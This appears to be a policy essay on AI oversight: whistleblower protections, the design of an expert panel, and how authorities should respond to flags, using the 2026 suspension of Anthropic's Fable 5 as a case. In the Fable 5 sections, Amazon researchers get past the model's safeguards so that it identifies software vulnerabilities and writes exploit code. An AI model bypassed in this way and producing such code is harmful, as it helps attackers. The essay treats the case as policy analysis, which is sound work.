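In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three AI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK reported the dismissals on 2 October in *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the two accounts that followed a week later.

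OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify what the three had done.

The researchers gave their version in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that advanced models can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

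The two accounts can both be partly true. Someone can share information for good safety reasons and still break a company's rules, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people who have been inconvenient. An outsider would need to see the policy, the messages and the investigation's findings to judge between the two accounts.

Whoever is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. The researchers wrote that they feared the communications about their departure had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. An employee who can't tell which details are forbidden will probably share as little as possible, and an evaluator may never learn what was left out. A company that invites evaluators in should give its staff a written list of what they may discuss and an independent person to ask when they are unsure.

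### What whistleblower laws protect

The main laws protect different people and different kinds of warning:

| | EU whistleblower directive | California's SB 53 | New York's general whistleblower law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff | Employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and some contractors, of any employer |
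| Subject | Breaches of the AI Act and certain other EU laws | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| Recipient | The employer or a public authority, and the public in some cases | Managers, colleagues with power to investigate, the state's attorney general or federal authorities | A supervisor or a public body |

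On 2 August 2026, the EU began protecting whistleblowers who make reports about the AI Act. An employer that punishes a whistleblower must prove that it acted for another, justified reason. Whistleblowers may go public if the authorities don't act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The AI Office also runs a secure channel for anonymous reports.

The directive's main gap is that it protects reports of breaches but not reports of dangers that break no rule. An employee who thought a model in testing was dangerous might find no rule that the company had broken, especially if the AI Act's research exemption applied. The directive may also be of little use to an employee in San Francisco, because member states' courts have limited power over employment there.

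California's law, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for safety when they report a serious enough danger, even if their company hasn't broken the law. It also requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If one of them releases a model in breach of its framework, it breaks the law, and these employees are protected when they report it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

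However, this protection applies only at companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above SB 53's compute threshold. Someone at a small company with a dangerous model below the threshold can't rely on it. New York's general law fits this case better because it covers dangers to the public at any employer. Illinois extended its general law in a similar way in 2025.

California's list of recipients also leaves out private evaluators. If an OpenAI employee in California sent METR a warning, SB 53 would probably not protect them, even if the warning was correct. It would protect them if they sent the same warning to a manager or the attorney general. Employees can easily reach embedded evaluators, but this gap makes it risky to confide in them.

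The rules for the EU's scientific panel create no channel for insiders. An employee who emailed a panel member at a university could not be sure the email counted as a report to a public authority. The safe route is to tell the AI Office, which can then decide whether to inform the panel. Lawmakers could fix this by naming the panel as a recipient of protected reports and giving it a secure inbox that at least a few members can read without going through officials.

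### Remedies

A cooling-off period would address conflicts of interest from jobs that members hold before and after their term. The EU panel has none, so an expert could leave an AI company shortly before applying and return as soon as the term ended. A complete ban on recent employees would exclude people who know how developers work. The panel could instead bar them from voting on a former employer for two years, or for as long as they hold its shares. It could also require members to wait a year after their term before joining a company whose model they had investigated. A longer wait would deter academics with insecure jobs from serving, unless the Commission paid them while they waited.

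Fixed terms protect a panel only if the government can't end them early. The vaccine committee had staggered terms without that protection, while the EU panel has some protection from dismissal but no staggering. Suppose the EU panel's members served a single four-year term and the Commission replaced 15 of them each year. The Commission would need three rounds of appointments to choose a majority, and members wouldn't have to please it to win another term, because they couldn't be reappointed. The panel would lose some experienced people, and a few members' technical knowledge might be out of date by their fourth year.

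Independent funding matters most for work that officials didn't request, such as the alerts that members now prepare unpaid. A small budget that the panel controlled would let members buy computing time or hire a specialist. The money could come from a levy on large developers, if the law fixed the amount and the payments went into a common fund. No company could then withdraw its share after a bad finding. The regulation doesn't mention members' legal costs, but the fund should also cover these if a company sued them over an alert.

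Random assignment would make it harder for officials to choose reviewers for their views. Suppose 12 members specialise in cyber risks and three of them already think a certain model is safe. Officials who chose a rapporteur and two contributors could pick those three, while a random draw would have a 1 in 220 chance of selecting them. The draw should include only members who have the right expertise and no conflict of interest. Random assignment would not correct an assumption that all 12 shared.

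Publishing minority opinions is the easiest remedy, and the one most likely to expose a shared mistake. The US biosecurity board set a useful precedent by publishing its split vote on one of the H5N1 papers. An alert backed by 28 members of the EU panel would fail, and the public might never learn that nearly half the panel had wanted to warn the AI Office. The panel could publish the vote count and a summary of each side's reasons once the developer had fixed any flaw that an attacker could use.

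However, publication can expose dissenters to retaliation, especially those whose employers depend on a developer for access. David Graham's case at the FDA shows that colleagues and managers can apply pressure too. Members should therefore be able to give their reasons anonymously. The secretariat would still need a confidential record of who voted, so that a court could check that nobody with a conflict of interest had taken part.

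## What should follow a flag, and who may overrule it?

Every flag should get a reply, and a credible one should usually lead to a request for information. Stronger measures should require more evidence and more protection for the provider. The authority should be able to disagree with the experts, but it should have to give its reasons by a deadline. In June 2026, the US government responded to a warning about two Anthropic models with an order that led to both going offline within hours, but it had no published standard for such an order.

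### From a reply to a withdrawal

An authority that receives a flag can respond in at least five ways:

| Measure | What happens | Cost if the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Logged reply | The authority records the flag and answers it | Almost none |
| Information request | The provider hands over test results, logs or other records | Staff time and some risk of leaks |
| Compelled evaluation | Officials or their appointees test the model | More staff time, computing and perhaps a delayed launch |
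| Temporary limits | The provider restricts some users or functions until a set date | Lost sales and a worse product |
| Withdrawal | The provider stops offering the model | Lost revenue and disruption for every customer |

More burdensome steps require stronger evidence, but an authority does not have to take the steps in order. If a flag came with a repeatable demonstration of a serious attack, officials could impose a temporary limit the same day and request the records afterwards.

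Temporary limits can also be narrow. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Homeland Security Secretary would have to consider requiring companies to be able to take measures such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving operations that depend on it to an earlier version. A hospital could keep using the model to summarise patients' notes while the provider blocked help with hacking.

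### Making the authority answer

Lawmakers can require the authority to meet a deadline, give its reasons, or publish them. They can also make an interim measure start automatically unless the authority rejects the flag.

A deadline stops officials from leaving a flag unanswered, but they can meet it simply by rejecting the flag. The EU's AI Office, for example, must decide on a qualified alert within two weeks but can close it without giving reasons. Requiring officials to give reasons makes careless rejections harder, because they have to address the evidence and a court or parliamentary committee can check their answer. Publishing the reasons lets everyone else check them too, although some will have to stay secret for a while.

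An automatic measure is the strongest of these options because it takes effect even if officials do nothing. But an automatic suspension could take a safe model offline because the responsible official was away. It would also give the panel much more power, so companies and governments would have more reason to try to influence its members. An automatic request for documents avoids most of these problems because it places little burden on the provider.

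The *AI Kill Switch Act* uses the opposite default. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an emergency order, but the request would fail if the Secretary did not decide within five days. The government could therefore keep the order in force without explaining why the company was wrong.

### The urgent procedure for medicines

EU medicines law separates the experts' recommendation from the decision. Article 107i of Directive 2001/83/EC provides an urgent procedure for safety problems that may require regulators to suspend or restrict a medicine:

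1. A member state or the European Commission starts the procedure, and EMA announces it.
2. The agency's drug safety committee, the PRAC, considers evidence from the companies and others. It makes a recommendation within 60 days, or sooner if the case is urgent enough.
3. A second body has 30 days to respond. This is EMA's main committee on human medicines if the review includes a medicine with EU-wide authorisation. Otherwise it is a group of national regulators.
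4. If the national regulators agree unanimously, they carry out their decision themselves. In all other cases the Commission makes a binding decision.

If the second body disagrees with the PRAC, it must attach a detailed explanation of its scientific grounds. A member state can suspend the medicine on its own territory in the meantime, but it must tell the others why by the next working day.

The bodies disagreed in the review of hydroxyethyl starch solutions, which hospitals used to replace lost blood volume. Regulators had restricted the solutions in 2013 because they increased the risk of kidney injury and death in critically ill patients, but some hospitals kept giving them to such patients. Sweden's regulator started the urgent procedure in October 2017. The PRAC recommended suspending the solutions in January 2018, and a majority of the national regulators agreed.

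The Commission then asked both bodies to consider whether some patients would be left without a good alternative, and whether tighter controls could work. The PRAC kept its recommendation, but the national regulators changed their position. In July 2018 the Commission kept the solutions on the market under stricter conditions. A later study showed that hospitals were still breaking the restrictions, and in May 2022 the Commission ordered a suspension.

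The PRAC had been right to doubt that restrictions would work. Overruling it was still legitimate, since how to weigh some patients' needs against others' safety is not purely a scientific question. It also helped that the decision rested on a prediction that regulators could check, and did check. But the first decision took nine months despite the short time limits, and the suspension came more than four years after the PRAC first recommended it, by which time most AI models would be obsolete.

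### The mpox decision of July 2022

Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) consults a committee of outside experts before deciding whether an outbreak is an international emergency. The Director-General can declare one even if the committee advises against it.

In June 2022, the committee on mpox advised against declaring an emergency. It met again on 21 July and could not agree. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told reporters that nine members had opposed a declaration and six had supported one. He declared an emergency on 23 July, when WHO had reports of more than 16,000 cases from 75 countries. No Director-General had declared an emergency before without a committee's support.

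WHO published both sides' reasons. Opponents of a declaration pointed out that few patients had become severely ill and that most cases were among men who have sex with men, whom a declaration might stigmatise. Supporters said case numbers were rising and that they expected further waves of infection.

Some critics thought WHO had wasted a month by not acting in June. African scientists complained that mpox had killed people in their region for years without a comparable response. The decision raised the question of what the committee was for if the Director-General could overrule its nine-to-six majority.

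The committee advises, and the Director-General is accountable for the decision. Tedros's choice was easier to defend because a declaration is a fairly mild measure. Its recommendations do not bind governments, and they expire after three months unless he renews them. A similar power would help when an AI panel is divided. If 27 of the EU panel's 60 members wanted to send an alert, the vote would fail, but officials who knew the result could still decide that so much concern justified an inquiry.

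### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

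Amazon's finding was in effect an expert flag, although it reached the government without any formal procedure. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreign persons inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all users worldwide.

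Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of the flaw.

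The two sides also disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock Mythos 5's full hacking abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. It found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

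Anthropic's comparison is the most specific evidence either side has made public. If it is accurate, the technique gave attackers almost nothing they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic had a strong interest in that result. Its tests also covered only the examples in the report, so they can't rule out that the same technique would have unlocked something worse.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that there had been no interagency review before the order and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing institute. Anthropic reports that CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that summary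 is fair, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified withdrawing the model.

It is also unclear how much warning Anthropic had. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked for Fable 5 to be taken down within 90 minutes. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports Sacks as saying that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model. The Fox Business source denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

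Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Since the technical fix was a narrow limit on one kind of request, officials could perhaps have ordered a temporary block on cybersecurity requests at the start and left Fable 5 available for everything else.

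### Acting without a published standard

Defenders of the order argue that an authority can't wait for certainty when a flaw might help foreign attackers. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the case for stopping access first and judging the technical merits later. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, doubts that Anthropic was wrong this time but warns that some company will probably insist that everything is fine when it is badly wrong. That risk is a good reason to let governments act quickly, even if the June order was a mistake.

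Critics objected mainly to how the government acted. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless" and wanted Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the government's approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but argued that if officials recalled any company's model over one narrow flaw, nearly all releases would stop.

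The legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the department cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, but its restrictions applied to foreigners from every country.

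The critics have the better argument, because a government can publish a standard in advance and still apply it within an hour. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish the technical parameters that concern it. That would help developers, but a list would be another fixed threshold, so the standard should also describe what kind of evidence justifies each measure.

Anthropic has proposed scoring each method of bypassing safeguards on four questions: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests were right. The criteria are sensible, but a company shouldn't write the standard by which officials judge its own products.

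### The voluntary framework for early access

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The executive order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

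The framework looked less voluntary than it sounded when OpenAI prepared its next release. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly as planned. The government approved a broad launch about 12 days later. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the framework. The left-leaning Center for American Progress and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, both call this de facto licensing.

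Early access is valuable because it lets experts flag a model before the public can use it. But the administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August and had not published it by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outside scientists can't tell which models it covers, and developers can't tell whether officials would treat them and their competitors alike.

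### What a provider is owed

An authority should tell the provider what it suspects, share enough of the evidence for the provider to respond, and explain what would resolve the problem. This also helps the authority. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was directly relevant to whether the order was necessary, and officials could have asked CAISI to check it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* urged the Commerce Department to explain the threat and the steps that would end it.

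Whether the authority should hear the provider before or after a measure starts depends on the harm that could happen in the meantime. Suppose suspending a safe model would cost $10 million a day, and leaving a dangerous one available would cause $200 million of harm a day. If the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the expected cost is $20 million for each day of waiting and $9 million for each day of suspension, so the authority should suspend the model first and hear the provider afterwards. If the chance is only 2%, waiting costs $4 million a day and suspension $9.8 million, so the hearing should come first.

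In both cases a faster hearing reduces the loss. Warning a provider in advance can also be risky if officials think it has hidden something, because the provider could alter the model or delete records. The *AI Kill Switch Act* partly addresses this risk by requiring a company that receives an emergency order to preserve the model's weights and usage data.

The bill gives a company 48 hours to ask for reconsideration of an order and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders it, which is reasonable in an emergency. The Secretary must also report the order to Congress. But the bill sets no end date for an order, so a temporary measure could become permanent without a new decision.

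It would also do little for models that fixed thresholds miss. As drafted, it covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after a serious incident outside structured testing, so an expert's warning alone would not be enough.

End dates matter because a company may not want to fight its government in court. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick's licence requirement applied "until further notice". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and relied on federal contracts, so it had good reasons to negotiate. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. If the order had been set to expire after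 14 days unless officials renewed it with written reasons, they would have had to justify keeping it whether or not anyone sued.

A provider should not be able to use its right to answer to delay a limit. The authority could give the provider a day to respond to a proposed limit and a week to contest one already in force. An independent reviewer with technical help could then uphold, narrow or end the limit. If the provider kept asking for more time, the limit would stay in place.

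### Hosted models and published weights

Withdrawal worked quickly in June because Anthropic ran both models on servers it controlled. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by midnight nobody could use either model, according to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic could restore access as easily, so the government could undo a mistaken withdrawal, but not the losses from it.

Once a model's weights are public, the developer loses control of the model, and export controls can work only at certain chokepoints, as Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. An authority could ask websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop offering the model. But suppose 10,000 people downloaded it in the first three days, which is how long Fable 5 was available before the order. Even if 99% of them deleted their copies, 100 people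 would still have one, and any of them could publish the model again.

For open-weight models, the important decision has to come before publication. A developer could give notice of its plans, let experts test the model for a few weeks, and hold back the weights if the experts raised a flag. This is the best place for an automatic interim measure, because a mistaken release can't be undone, while a short hold only delays the release of a safe model. The hold should still end on a fixed date unless the authority gives reasons for extending it, because researchers and small companies rely on open models and an official could otherwise block one by doing nothing.

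Such a rule could not apply to every small model without overwhelming the experts. It could cover models that a threshold or an expert had already flagged, but someone would have to notice the danger before release. The EU's panel is poorly placed to do this because its alerts may not cover unreleased models. If a dangerous model is already public, the most useful response is often to warn the people whose systems it could attack.

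### When officials ignore a flag

Officials may ignore a flag, whatever its quality, because they are short of staff, want to protect a national company, or hope the problem will go away. A cautious official may also find it safer to do nothing, because wrongly withdrawing a model makes headlines immediately, while wrongly refusing to withdraw one may never come to light.

If an authority published its reasons for rejecting a flag, outsiders could check them. If the reason was that other models could do the same thing, researchers could test whether that was true. If it was a provider's promise to add a filter, they could test whether the filter worked. Hydroxyethyl starch is a good precedent because regulators set conditions and later found that hospitals had not followed them.

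An authority would have to delay publishing some refusals. It might publish the number of open flags every quarter and its reasons for each refusal after six months, omitting instructions that would help an attacker. It could also omit the provider's name if the flag proved groundless, since a company can lose customers over even a rejected accusation. A parliamentary committee or court could see the unredacted version earlier.

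Publication would still give an incomplete picture, because a refused flag usually gets no further investigation. If an authority rejected 40 flags and two of the models later caused serious incidents, it made at least two mistakes, but some of the other 38 refusals may also have been wrong. A separate body could re-examine a few randomly chosen refusals each year, so officials would know that it might check a refusal even if nothing went wrong.
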